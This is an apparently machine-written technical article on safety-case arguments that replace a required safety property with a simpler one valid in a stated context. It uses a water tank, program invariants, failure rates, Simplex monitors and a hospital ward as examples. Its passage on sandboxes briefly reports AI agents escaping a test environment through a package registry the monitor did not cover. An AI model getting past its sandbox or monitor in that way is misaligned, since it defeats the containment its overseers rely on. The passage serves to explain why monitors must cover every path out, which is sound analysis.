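# Replacing a required safety property with a simpler one that suffices in a stated context

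## What it means to replace a safety property with a simpler one

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Developers and operators write safety cases, and regulators review them in nuclear power, offshore oil, medical devices and other industries. Often the property that matters is hard to prove directly, but a simpler property of one component is easy to check. The writers then prove the simpler property and argue that it is enough under stated conditions of use.

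The conditions of use belong to the definition. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, ask for an argument that a system is "adequately safe for a given application in a given environment". They point out that nobody can call a component safe in isolation. Quick response may have no bearing on safety in a system that only gives advice, while accuracy in the same system may matter a good deal. What a manufacturer can show is that the component does what its specification promises, and the rest depends on where somebody installs it. (The wider term "assurance case" covers the same kind of argument about security, reliability or any other critical property.)

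### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement in a safety case that is either true or false and needs support. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a short introduction from the London safety consultancy Adelard, gives "Unit testing is complete" as one example. Evidence is whatever the developer can point to, such as a test report, a reliability analysis or a wiring diagram. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. In a real case, the argument has many layers. A top claim such as "the plant is safe to operate" rests on narrower claims, which rest on still narrower ones, down to claims that rest directly on evidence.

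Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces the approach to a change in British regulation. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create a risk should control it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, recommended goal-based safety cases for the offshore industry. Within a decade, the industry's reportable accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75 per cent, though this before-and-after comparison doesn't show how much of the fall the safety cases caused.

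A developer who is given a goal can choose the evidence for meeting it, but somebody then has to explain why that evidence is enough. British nuclear engineers met this problem in the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American reactor design whose shutdown system relied on computers. They had no good way to cover computers in their usual narrative reports, so they added an explicit argument that the evidence showed the goals were met.

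Some of those who refined the method in the 1990s drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s divided everyday arguments into four parts. The grounds are the facts of the case, and the claim is the conclusion drawn from them. The warrant is the general rule that justifies drawing that conclusion, and the backing is the reason to trust the rule. Bishop and colleagues match Toulmin's grounds to evidence, and the warrant and backing together to the argument. When one property replaces another, the warrant needs the most care because it has to explain why the simpler property is enough.

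### Two notations

Safety cases are long, and reviewers used to complain that they had to extract the argument from the prose. Two notations for diagramming the argument are now common. Adelard developed Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional body, now maintains its definition. The two differ mostly in vocabulary and shapes.

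| Role in the argument | CAE | GSN |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that needs support | Claim | Goal (rectangle) |
| Reasoning from lower statements to a higher one | Argument | Strategy (parallelogram) |
| Item that supports a statement directly | Evidence | Solution (circle) |
| Condition under which the reasoning works | Side-claim, or side-warrant | Assumption (oval marked A) |

GSN also has justification nodes, for the writer's reasons, and context nodes, whose exact meaning its users dispute.

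In SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), an author who draws two supporting goals under a parent goal asserts that the truth of both is sufficient to establish the parent. The standard warns that drawing the diagram does not make the assertion true.

Both GSN and CAE also let the author leave out the reasoning. In GSN, a goal may connect directly to its supporting goals with no strategy in between. Rushby objects that different readers will then supply different reasons, and credits CAE with being stricter. But Adelard calls CAE's argument element optional where the approach is straightforward or the audience already understands it. Omitting the reasoning is a bad choice when a step replaces one property with another, because the omitted element should explain why the replacement is good enough.

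### The form of the step

Call the property that must hold for the system to count as safe the required property, R. Call the simpler property that the developer proves in its place the substitute property, Q. The operating context, C, is the set of stated conditions of use and environment under which Q is supposed to be enough. The substitution step is then the inference

C ∧ Q ⇒ R

or in words: if C and Q hold, then R holds. In CAE the context and the reason why Q is enough go into a side-claim, an extra claim with support of its own that makes an argument step valid. Netkachova, Netkachov and Bloomfield (2015), in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Building Blocks*, give this element the job of explaining whether the top claim follows from the claims below it, and under which circumstances.

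A water tank is enough to show how this works. Let R be "the tank never overflows". To prove R directly, an engineer would have to follow the water level through every way of running the plant. But the pump that fills the tank has a cut-off timer, and a timer is easy to test. So let Q be "the pump never runs longer than 3 minutes". On its own Q tells us nothing about overflowing, since for all it says the tank might hold a bucketful. The context C fills the gap:

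- the inflow is at most 100 litres a minute;
- each run starts with at least 400 litres of free space;
- there is no other inlet.

A single run now brings in at most 3 × 100 = 300 litres. At least 400 litres are free, so R follows, with 100 litres to spare.

Suppose a contractor later fits a stronger pump, which delivers 150 litres a minute. The timer works as before, so Q still holds. But a full run now brings in 450 litres, and if it starts with only 400 litres free, 50 litres overflow and R is false. R can fail at any pump rate above 400 ÷ 3, or about 133 litres a minute, and more testing of the timer would not reveal the problem.

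The clause about free space matters because two full runs of the original pump in quick succession bring in 600 litres, even when the timer cuts the pump off correctly both times. C rules this out by requiring 400 free litres at the start of each run, so someone at the plant has to make sure the tank has drained.

### Sufficient and necessary, deductive and inductive

A condition is sufficient for R if R must hold whenever the condition does, and necessary for R if R cannot hold without it. In the tank example, C and Q together are sufficient, but Q is not necessary, because a five-minute run into an empty 1,000-litre tank violates Q and spills nothing. A violation of Q therefore means only that this argument no longer supports R, not that the tank has overflowed or will. In exchange for a simpler property, the developer gives up some safe runs that Q forbids, such as three and a half minutes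 at 100 litres a minute into 400 free litres.

The dangerous mistake is to prove a necessary property and treat it as sufficient. "The tank did not overflow during a month of trials" is necessary for R, because a tank that never overflows did not overflow in the trials. It is far from sufficient, because the trial month may have been dry, with short runs and an operator who watched the gauge.

Steps also differ in strength. The conclusion of a deductive step must be true if its premises are, while an inductive step only makes its conclusion likely. "Twenty other sites use this timer and none has had an overflow, so this site will not have one" is inductive, though it might still be a decent reason for some purposes. The calculation with 300 and 400 litres is meant to be deductive.

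People disagree about how much of a safety case should be deductive. The pioneers expected their arguments to be inductive throughout, since nobody can test every path through a piece of software or foresee every environment. Rushby proposes to confine all doubt to the lowest level, where evidence supports the lowest claims, and to make every step above that deductive. He argues that reviewers, like other people, tend to look for confirmation of what they already believe, and that an inductive step gives them no clear test to apply. This tempts authors to add more supporting items just in case. With a deductive step, reviewers can check whether the conclusion follows. Rushby calls the proposal radical and leaves open whether it is feasible in practice.

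*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for stricter safety cases, takes a similar position but allows for unfinished work. An author who cannot yet make a step deductive can add a side-claim amounting to "something missing here". This makes the step formally deductive, and the gap stays visible because no evidence supports the side-claim. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) keep the rule that the subclaims and the side-claim together should entail the parent claim. They add that authors should flag any step where this fails and treat it with special care.

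Rushby also regrets Toulmin's influence on the field. Classical logic lets us assess the form of an argument without considering its subject, and he thinks Toulmin's scheme loses this advantage. Substitution doesn't require Toulmin's scheme, even though whether a pump timer protects a tank depends on facts about pumps and tanks. The author can state those facts as premises in the side-claim and use ordinary logic for the rest.

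Because R is deduced from C and Q, any doubt about them carries over to R. Even after a thousand successful tests of the timer, Q is only very likely, and a flow measurement taken last spring becomes weaker evidence for the first clause of C each month.

### Three claims that need separate support

Three claims are easy to confuse, especially when a single line in a diagram represents all of them: that Q is true, that C is true, and that C and Q together imply R. Evidence for one is usually not evidence for the other two.

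To check the first claim, the engineer can test the timer on a bench and inspect the relay that cuts the power. The claim is false if the relay contacts can weld together and keep the pump running.

Checking the second claim takes different work, mostly on site. Somebody has to measure the flow, read the level before each run and walk along the pipework looking for other inlets. The stronger pump made this claim false, and so would a rainwater pipe if somebody connected one later.

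In the tank example, the third claim relies on an unstated assumption that water enters only while the pump runs. Suppose the water supply stands higher than the tank, and water keeps siphoning through the pump's pipe after the motor stops. The pump ran for three minutes, the inflow never exceeded 100 litres a minute, the tank had 400 litres free at the start, and there is no other inlet, so Q and C are both true as written. But if water flows at the full 100 litres a minute throughout, the tank is full one minute after the motor stops, and then it overflows. Changing the third clause of C to "no water enters except while the pump runs" makes the step deductive.

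Rushby gives a blunter example of a conclusion that does not follow from true premises. Showing that an aeroplane's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe does not show that the aeroplane is safe. He contrasts this with a timing requirement of 10 milliseconds, which a designer splits into limits of 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds for three subsystems. The limits add up to 9, so the argument can work if the mechanism joining the subsystems takes no more than the remaining millisecond.

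Q and C have the same logical standing because R depends on both, which is why Rushby finds little difference between an assumption and any other premise. They differ a great deal in practice. The developer builds Q into the product, whereas C describes what other people will do with the product, and those people can change what they do after the regulator approves the case.

C is also the claim that authors most easily leave unsupported. SCSC defines an assumption in GSN as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) often omits the side-claims from its diagrams for brevity, but notes that a real application would have to state and justify them. Omitting them is reasonable in teaching material, but in a safety case that somebody relies on, an unsupported C leaves R unsupported too, however good the proof of Q. *Modular Assurance of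 Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) gives the general rule that confidence in a conclusion depends on the justification for the reasoning step and on each premise separately.

### What the move is called

The literature has no single name for it. The closest thing to a standard vocabulary comes from Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, who studied the structure of real cases and distilled a small set of reusable argument steps for CAE. The cases came from the defence, medical, financial and nuclear sectors, and Netkachova and colleagues report that five blocks captured most of what the authors of those cases were trying to express. A reader who goes looking for the move will find it under several headings:

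- **Substitution**, one of the five CAE blocks, exchanges a claim about one object for a claim about an equivalent object. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how to argue that an AI model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities, loosens "equivalent" to "similar".
- **Concretion**, another CAE block, makes a vague claim precise. A developer might replace "the system is safe" with a limit on the probability of particular losses.
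- **Refinement** is the word in *PLACIDUS* (2024), a work on assurance cases for whole families of products. If the lower claims are true, the parent claim should hold, and a case in which every step meets that standard counts as deductive.
- **From measured to useful** is how Bloomfield and Rushby describe the step just above the evidence. Tests that exercised the code to a demanding standard and found no faults are the measured claim, and "there is no unreachable code" is the useful one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses the same pair of words for AI models.
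- **Sufficiency** is the idea behind the lines in a GSN diagram, where the supporting goals are supposed to be enough for the parent.

The simpler property Q has to imply the required property R only where C holds, and R does not have to imply Q. The two properties therefore don't need to be equivalent or even similar. In the tank example, a three-minute limit on the pump is not equivalent to the tank never overflowing, and hardly resembles it.

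## Choosing the simpler property to prove

A developer can choose from many properties to prove in place of the required property R. Identifying why R is too hard to prove is a good first step, because different obstacles call for different substitutes.

### Why the required property is out of reach

The required property, R, is usually a statement about the world. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) defines a requirement only by the change a system should bring about in its surroundings, and leaves the means to a separate specification. For example, "the tank never overflows" is about water, whereas a proof is about a program or a design. If the engineers' assumptions about the world are right, a proof can show that the specification meets the written requirements and that the program meets the specification, but it can't show that those assumptions are right.

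R also covers every input and every moment. Computer scientists use "safety property" in a narrow sense, for a statement that something bad never happens. One bad run refutes such a statement, and no number of good runs establishes it. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, write the safety of a program P as

∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s)

which means that for every input x and every number of steps s, running P on x for s steps produces no violation. Logicians call this a Π₁ statement: a "for all" in front of something that a computer can check case by case. Each test settles one pair of x and s. A real computer has finite memory, so in principle somebody could check all its states, but n bits of memory allow up to 2ⁿ of them. At 300 bits that is already more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

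No procedure can decide safety for every program either. If a method could correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe, it could also be used to tell which programs finish. For any program M, we could build a new program that first simulates M harmlessly and then, if M finishes, does something forbidden. The new program is unsafe exactly when M finishes, so the method's verdict on it would reveal whether M finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that for every program. Safety is therefore undecidable, though engineers can and do prove particular programs safe. For someone certifying a single product, undecidability mainly explains why no tool can be guaranteed to give an answer about R, and why tool builders aim at properties that are easier to check.

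Failures can also be too rare to test for. American aviation guidance uses a figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain how such a figure might be derived. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures, the allowable rate for each failure is about 10⁻⁹ per hour. A test rig running continuously would need about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours.

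Testing can support less demanding targets. Littlewood and Rushby accept realistic random testing as credible evidence for failure probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000, which is enough for many systems. Kang and Kim set a stricter standard than most engineering needs. They count a statement as assured only when somebody has a proof of it, so by their definition a clean test record gives no assurance about the next input.

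### A stronger property with an easier proof

Bradley's *Understanding IC3* uses a program to show how the obvious proof of a true property can fail. The program has two whole numbers, x and y, which both start at 1. Each step replaces both with x + y. The property, R, is that y is always at least 1.

R is true, but the obvious proof, by induction, fails only because R does not constrain x. The induction must show that R holds at the start and that every step preserves it. R holds at the start because y = 1. For the step, we may assume only that y is at least 1, and the next y is x + y. If x = −5 and y = 1, the next y is −4, which violates R. The program never reaches that state, since its values of (x, y) are (1, 1), (2, 2), (4, 4), (8, 8) and so on.

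So let Q be "x is at least 0 and y is at least 1". Both parts hold at the start. If both hold before a step, then x + y is at least 1, so both new values are at least 1 and Q holds again. Q therefore always holds, and so does R, which is one half of Q. This is called inductive strengthening. Here the developer has to find both halves together, because a step doesn't always preserve "x is at least 0" by itself either. If x = 0 and y = −5, the next x is −5.

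Kang and Kim describe the general pattern, in which the developer looks for an invariant. This is a property of the program's states that holds in every initial state, is preserved by every step, and rules out a violation. Each check concerns a single state or a single step, so a finite proof can cover infinitely many runs.

A stronger property can be easier to prove by induction, because the property is also the premise of every step and a stronger premise gives the developer more to work with. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, take the view that a weaker property comes with weaker proof obligations. That is right about the conclusion the developer has to reach, but a weaker property also gives the developer less to assume at each step.

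Finding Q is difficult. An automatic solver can find a state in which the induction fails, such as x = −5 and y = 1, and the developer can then look for an extra clause that rules that state out. Bradley's algorithm IC3, which checks hardware designs, automates this search. Q can also be too strong. If the program started with x = −1 and y = 3, y would take the values 3, 2, 4, 8 and so on. R would be true but Q would be false from the start, so a developer who insisted on this Q would have to reject a safe program.

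Q implies R in any operating context, since anything that satisfies "x is at least 0 and y is at least 1" also satisfies "y is at least 1". The proof of Q, however, depends on the context C. It assumes that nothing else writes to x. If another process sets x to −5 while y is 1, the next step makes y equal to −4. The proof also assumes ordinary arithmetic. On a machine with 32-bit signed integers, the 31st step should produce 2³¹, which is one too large to store, and on typical hardware the result wraps round to −2,147,483,648. Kang and Kim state the general condition that a proof about a model covers the deployed system only if the deployed system can do nothing that the model cannot. A reviewer who looks for context only at the substitution step will miss these conditions.

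### A worst-case bound

We can often compute an upper bound on a quantity whose exact value we can't compute. The 300 litres in the tank example were such a bound, since less might flow in.

The same idea applies to the states of a program. An over-approximation is a set that contains every state the program can reach, and possibly some that it can't. If no state in this set is dangerous, the program is safe. The invariant for x and y is an over-approximation that allows x = 7 and y = 3, a state the program never reaches. The proof can then use a simple description, such as "x is at least 0 and y is at least 1", instead of a set that nobody could list.

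Some safe systems fail the simpler check. Suppose a controller must complete each cycle within 10 milliseconds. Its fixed work takes at most 2 milliseconds, a filter for cold weather at most 5, and a filter for hot weather at most 4. These add up to 11 milliseconds, which exceeds the limit. But the two filters never run in the same cycle, so the true worst case is 2 + 5 = 7 milliseconds, and the controller is safe. The developer can buy a faster processor that the product doesn't need, or refine the analysis to account for the weather. The refined bound relies on the additional claim that the filters never run in the same cycle, and that claim needs support. IC3 uses a similar kind of refinement. It keeps a series of sets, each containing every state the system can reach within a certain number of steps, and tightens them when they include states that lead to an error.

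A bound proves safety if it passes the check, but a failed check is inconclusive. Any error in the bound must therefore make the check harder to pass. The longest time observed in 10,000 trial runs is only a lower limit on the worst case, since an untried input might take longer. Adding a 20 per cent safety margin makes the figure more plausible as an upper bound but doesn't guarantee that it is one.

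Bounds of this kind can support very strong claims about a component. Burns and Littlewood (2010) study systems with two redundant channels. They use static analysis, which examines code without running it, to argue that one channel will never miss a deadline. They claim zero failures for this channel, whereas the usual practice is to estimate how often it fails.

### Freedom from faults in place of a failure rate

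For software, the usual reliability claim is a failure rate, for instance that a reactor's protection system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. (A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act.) The alternative is to claim that the software contains no fault capable of causing such a failure. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, compare the two claims by asking how likely the software is to get through its whole working life. Their figures for three imagined products show how quickly a low failure rate stops being enough:

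| Product | Demands over its life | Survival at 10⁻⁹ failures per demand | At 10⁻⁷ | At 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear protection system | 60 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 | 0.94 |
| Flight-critical system, 400 airliners | 3.6 million | 0.9964 | 0.698 | about 0 |
| Critical system in a million cars | 3 billion | 0.05 | about 0 | about 0 |

Now let p be the probability that the software is free of faults, and f the probability that it fails on a given demand if it is faulty. Rushby writes the probability of surviving n demands as

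p + (1 − p) × (1 − f)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first doesn't depend on n. If p is 0.9, the probability of survival is at least 0.9 in every row of the table, however large the fleet. So if R is "with 90 per cent probability, this failure never happens in the life of the fleet", then "the software is 90 per cent likely to be fault-free" is a sufficient Q. No feasible amount of testing would have established R directly for the airliners or the cars.

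Another important advantage of the fault-free claim is that it doesn't depend on how the program is used. A program without faults has a failure rate of zero under every pattern of use, but the failure rate of a program with faults can change with the pattern. Suppose a program fails on one unusual kind of demand and handles everything else correctly. At the site where engineers tested it, 1 demand in 10,000 is of that kind, so the failure rate is 10⁻⁴. At another site, where 1 demand in 100 is of that kind, the same program has a failure rate of 10⁻². For this reason, Littlewood and Rushby count random testing as statistically valid only if the testers select each kind of case exactly as often as it arises in real operation. They also require the testers to have a sound way to tell whether each result is right.

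Littlewood and Rushby call software perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. They avoid "correct" because that means conforming to a detailed specification, which may be wrong. Since nobody can be certain that software is perfect, they call it "possibly perfect" and estimate the probability that it is.

The idea came out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The station has two protection systems, and either can shut the reactor down. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to call it perfect, and its target was at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and far simpler. Experiments have shown that multiplying the failure rates of two such channels doesn't give the rate at which both fail, because some demands are hard for both, and a failure of one makes a failure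 of the other more likely. Two channels that each fail at a rate of 10⁻³ therefore can't be assumed to fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁶.

Multiplication becomes legitimate when the claim about the second channel is a claim of perfection. Let pA be the probability that channel A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that channel B is imperfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Whether B is imperfect is a fact about B as a whole and has nothing to do with today's demand, so learning it doesn't change the probability that A fails today. Therefore

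P(system fails on a random demand) ≤ pA × pB

The formula treats pA and pB as known. Real assessors only have estimates, and a doubt about one channel can spread to the other. If A fails a test, for example, they may wonder whether both design teams misunderstood what the reactor needs. To cover this, Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability k that a common fault defeats both channels (they write it as C, which here already stands for the context). With PA and PB for the assessors' estimates, the bound becomes

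k + (1 − k) × PA × PB

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for k, 10⁻³ for PA and 10⁻² for PB. The result is about 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands, and half of this comes from k. If better engineering reduced both PA and PB to 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be slightly above 10⁻⁵. Past a certain point, further work on the channels barely lowers the total unless somebody also reduces the doubt about what they share.

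Littlewood and Rushby admit that the idea of assigning a probability to imperfection, such as 10⁻², was new and that nobody had experience in assessing such probabilities, so they chose a value they considered very cautious. Bertolino and Strigini are more sceptical and think that even moderate trust in perfection is very hard to obtain, except perhaps for extremely simple programs, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold. They also complain that nobody collects helpful statistics, such as how often a given method of proof has missed a fault. Going back to failure rates doesn't avoid this difficulty. Povyakalo and Strigini observe that good development practice may well make faults less likely, but that there is no scientific basis for inferring any particular failure rate from it.

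A claim of perfection also gives no information about how badly the software would behave if the claim were wrong. Bertolino and Strigini mention that the Space Shuttle's software, when first delivered, had a bug that caused a synchronisation error in more than 1 in 100 start-ups. A modest amount of realistic testing can guard against software that bad. Rushby points out a further problem for regulators, which is that if each of ten aircraft types is 90 per cent likely to be fault-free, at least one probably has a fault. He argues that confidence in that case has to build up from failure-free flying, starting with a small fleet over a short period.

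### A claim about a monitor in place of the program

Some programs are too complicated, or change too often, for any useful proof. The developer can instead prove a property of a second, simpler component that checks what the program does and intervenes when necessary.

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", dated to 2001 by Crenshaw (2008). A Simplex system has an advanced controller that performs well but is unverified, and a simpler baseline controller. Engineers have proved that the baseline controller keeps the plant safe if it takes over while the plant is in a set of states called the recoverable region. A small decision module checks the plant's state at regular intervals and switches to the baseline controller before the plant can leave this region. Phan (2019) uses a trained neural network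 as the advanced controller, and only the baseline controller and the decision module need certification.

For example, suppose a motorised trolley must not hit a wall. Its motor can't push it faster than 2 metres a second, and its brake slows it by 1 metre per second every second, so it can always stop within 2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 2 metres. The decision module measures the distance to the wall ten times a second and applies the brake if it is below 2.5 metres. The trolley moves at most 0.2 metres between checks, so it is at least 2.3 metres from the wall when the brake is applied, and it stops with at least 0.3 metres to spare. This argument doesn't depend on the steering software, so it holds even if that software is a neural network that the owner retrains every night.

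Like a worst-case bound, the design can be stricter than necessary. A trolley moving at 0.2 metres a second could stop within 2 centimetres, but the module still halts it 2.5 metres from the wall. A rule that used the actual speed would waste less space, but the proof would then also depend on the speed sensor. For real plants, the hard part is computing the recoverable region. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, find it with a function of the plant's state that starts below zero and can't rise above zero while the baseline controller is in charge. This condition is again an invariant, in a form suited to continuously changing physical quantities.

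The trolley argument depends on several conditions in its context, one of which is that the brake works as well as calculated. On a wet floor that halves the brake's effect, the stopping distance doubles to 4 metres, and the trolley hits the wall even though the module switched when it should. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha raise this problem for Simplex in general, because a physical failure can change how the plant responds, and the original design may then no longer work. One remedy is to monitor the condition itself, here the floor's grip.

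The other condition is that every relevant action passes through the monitor. If a technician fits a remote control that drives the motor directly, the decision module can still apply all its rules correctly, but it no longer controls everything that moves the trolley. Kang and Kim make this point about sandboxes, the closed environments in which people run software they don't trust. A sandbox blocks forbidden steps without anyone having to prove the program inside safe, but it contains the program only if every way out passes through the monitor. If the ways out are few enough to list, an engineer can check each one, and the remaining risk is that the list doesn't match the system as installed. If nobody can list them, the developer has to prove another "for all" statement, this time about paths. Their example is the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment in July 2026, through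 a package registry that the monitor did not cover. The monitor therefore helps only to the extent that the paths are easier to check than the program's behaviour. They certainly are for a trolley with one motor cable, but may not be for a computer with a network connection.

Choosing the right property to monitor matters as much as building the monitor correctly. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, on which a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as implausible and therefore as a sign of a faulty data bus. The aircraft was going through a series of stalls and really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as designed and triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. Proving the monitor perfect would have achieved very little, because the property it checked was a poor guide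 to whether the data bus was faulty.

An alarm also has to have an effect. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel on the way to London, although there was plenty in other tanks. An independent unit monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby propose taking the monitored property directly from the safety case, for example an acceptable distribution of fuel among the tanks. They think such a monitor could have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight, probably with few false alarms.

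### How much the context has to carry

Since C and Q together have to imply R, C has to supply whatever Q leaves out. If Q is R itself, or a strengthening of it such as the claim about x and y, Q implies R without C. If Q is just "the pump has a timer", C has to guarantee almost by itself that the tank won't overflow.

Between these extremes, the trade-off can sometimes be calculated exactly. The free space the tank needs at the start of a run is the inflow multiplied by the time limit. At 100 litres a minute, relaxing the limit from three minutes to five means C has to guarantee 500 litres, more than the 400 it guaranteed before. If the limit is tightened to one minute, 400 litres are enough for any inflow up to 400 litres a minute, so the contractor's stronger pump, at 150 litres a minute, would have done no harm.

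To prove that a system is free from faults, a developer needs the context to specify only the range of demands that can arise. Proving a low failure rate also requires the context to specify how often each kind of demand arises, which is hard to know and likely to change.

A stronger Q isn't always better. The one-minute timer makes the pump start three times as often for the same amount of water, and a claim of perfection may be impossible to support. But a developer who weakens Q to make the proof easier leaves the remaining work to whoever has to keep C true. In the tank example, that is the staff on site, who may never have seen the proof.

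## Stating the operating context

Staff can maintain the operating context only if someone has told them what it includes. Suppose a hospital buys heart monitors for a ward. The required property, R, is: whenever a patient's heart stops, a nurse is at the bedside within 3 minutes. The manufacturer can't prove R because it doesn't run the ward, so it proves a substitute property, Q: the monitor sends an alert to the nurses' pagers within 10 seconds of the heart rate leaving the limits staff have set for that patient. Whether Q is enough depends on what happens between the alert and the nurse's arrival.

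### What belongs in the context

*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* asks for descriptions of the system, its environment and its intended use. On the ward, these break down into seven kinds of condition:

| Kind of condition | On the ward |
|---|---|
| Environment | A nurse can walk from anywhere on the ward to any bed in 60 seconds |
| Users | The nurses on duty carry their pagers and respond to them |
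| Load | A nurse who receives an alert needs at most 90 seconds to finish dealing with an earlier one |
| Duration | A shift lasts at most 12 hours, and a pager's battery lasts 14 |
| Configuration | Staff have set each monitor's limits so that a stopped heart falls outside them |
| Connected systems | The hospital's radio network delivers each alert within 5 seconds |
| Behaviour of others | Visitors don't unplug monitors, and other wards don't call the nurses away |

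The nurse then arrives after at most 10 + 5 + 90 + 60 = 165 seconds, with 15 seconds to spare. This sum includes only the delivery time, the wait and the walk, but the 165-second limit may not hold if any other condition fails. For example, if a pager's battery is flat, no alert arrives.

Users' habits can determine how engineers build a product. According to the Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (SCSC, 2021), American airbags are larger than British ones and inflate faster because fewer Americans wear seat belts. An airbag that inflates fast enough for a belted driver may be too slow for an unbelted one, so the stated context has to include whether drivers wear seat belts.

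The guidance defines a claim as including the conditions and length of time for which it applies. A claim with no time limit implicitly assumes that batteries last forever. The guidance also warns that people easily overlook simple details of connected systems, such as units of measurement, and that one component may use up a resource that another needs. For example, if the pager network starts to carry X-ray images too, a large scan could delay an alert even though the monitor and the X-ray machine both work as specified.

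Several of these conditions may seem obvious to someone who knows the ward well, but they need to be written down so that others can check them, monitor them and pass them on to the next user. For example, if the hospital moves the monitors to a larger ward where the walk can take 90 seconds, the worst case rises to 195 seconds and R can fail. The manufacturer's test results won't reveal this problem, because the move doesn't change them, but a manager who has the list of conditions will see the 60-second limit and time the walk.

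Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, describe a similar problem in automated driving. To follow their own safety argument, developers often draw on knowledge that outside assessors lack. Loba and colleagues therefore want the argument to include a separate part that explains the system, its operation and the company's vocabulary.

### The weakest context that works

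Every condition in C rules out some sites, so it is worth knowing how little would be enough. The step from C and Q to R fails only if there is a situation in which C and Q are both true and R is false. A context that excludes every situation with Q true and R false therefore makes the step valid, and it doesn't have to exclude anything else. What remains is every situation in which Q is false or R is true, or in symbols

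¬Q ∨ R

The context ¬Q ∨ R is the weakest sufficient one because it contains every other context that makes the step valid. In any situation such a context allows, either Q is false, or Q is true and R must also be true because the step is valid. Both cases satisfy ¬Q ∨ R. Allowing situations where Q is false is harmless because the step also requires Q.

In the tank example, an inflow limit of about 133 litres a minute would be enough, but the stated context allows only 100. A pump that delivers 120 litres a minute breaks the stated condition but adds at most 360 litres, which fit into the 400 litres of free space. The owner has lost the justification for R, although R is still true. A reviewer who learns of the new pump should ask for a new calculation, but can't conclude from the breach alone that the tank is unsafe.

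The pump's limit of 133 litres a minute has to be safe for the longest run the timer allows. A run at 200 litres a minute is also harmless if the operator stops it after two minutes, but the limit can't depend on the operator doing so.

On the ward, the monitor may use 10 of the 180 seconds, which leaves 170 for everything else. The weakest condition on the remaining times is therefore

delivery + wait + walk ≤ 170 seconds

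The stated context instead sets separate limits of 5, 90 and 60 seconds. These limits rule out some safe wards, such as one where the walk takes up to 100 seconds but nobody ever waits more than 65. But they are easier to check, because a building manager can time the walk without knowing how busy the nurses are.

An author can't use the weakest context, ¬Q ∨ R, as C in the safety case. Once Q is true, this context holds only if R is true, so checking it would mean checking R, which the substitution was supposed to avoid. The weakest context is useful mainly for measuring margins, such as the 15 seconds on the ward or the 33 litres a minute at the tank.

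### GSN context elements and Graydon's critique

Authors have several ways to record a condition, and each suits a different kind of statement:

| Form | Possible entry for the ward |
|---|---|
| GSN context | "The ward: Ward 4, as shown on the current floor plan" |
| GSN assumption | "Visitors do not unplug monitors", without support |
| GSN justification | "Timed walks are an accepted way to measure response" |
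| CAE side-claim | "A nurse can reach any bed in 60 seconds", with timed walks as evidence |
| Assume-guarantee contract | "If at most 50 pagers are in use, the network delivers alerts within 5 seconds" |
| Operational design domain | "Adult wards with full radio coverage" |

The GSN context element has caused the most confusion. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument*, takes an example from the GSN standard in which the top goal is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. A context element beside it reads "Control System Definition". Graydon considers three things that the author might mean:

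- The system in operation matches the definition. Somebody then has to check this, because the safety conclusion depends on it.
- The definition identifies the system that the goal is about. This is a clarification, neither true nor false.
- The reader can look up details in the definition. The effect on the argument is then unclear, because readers could take anything from the document.

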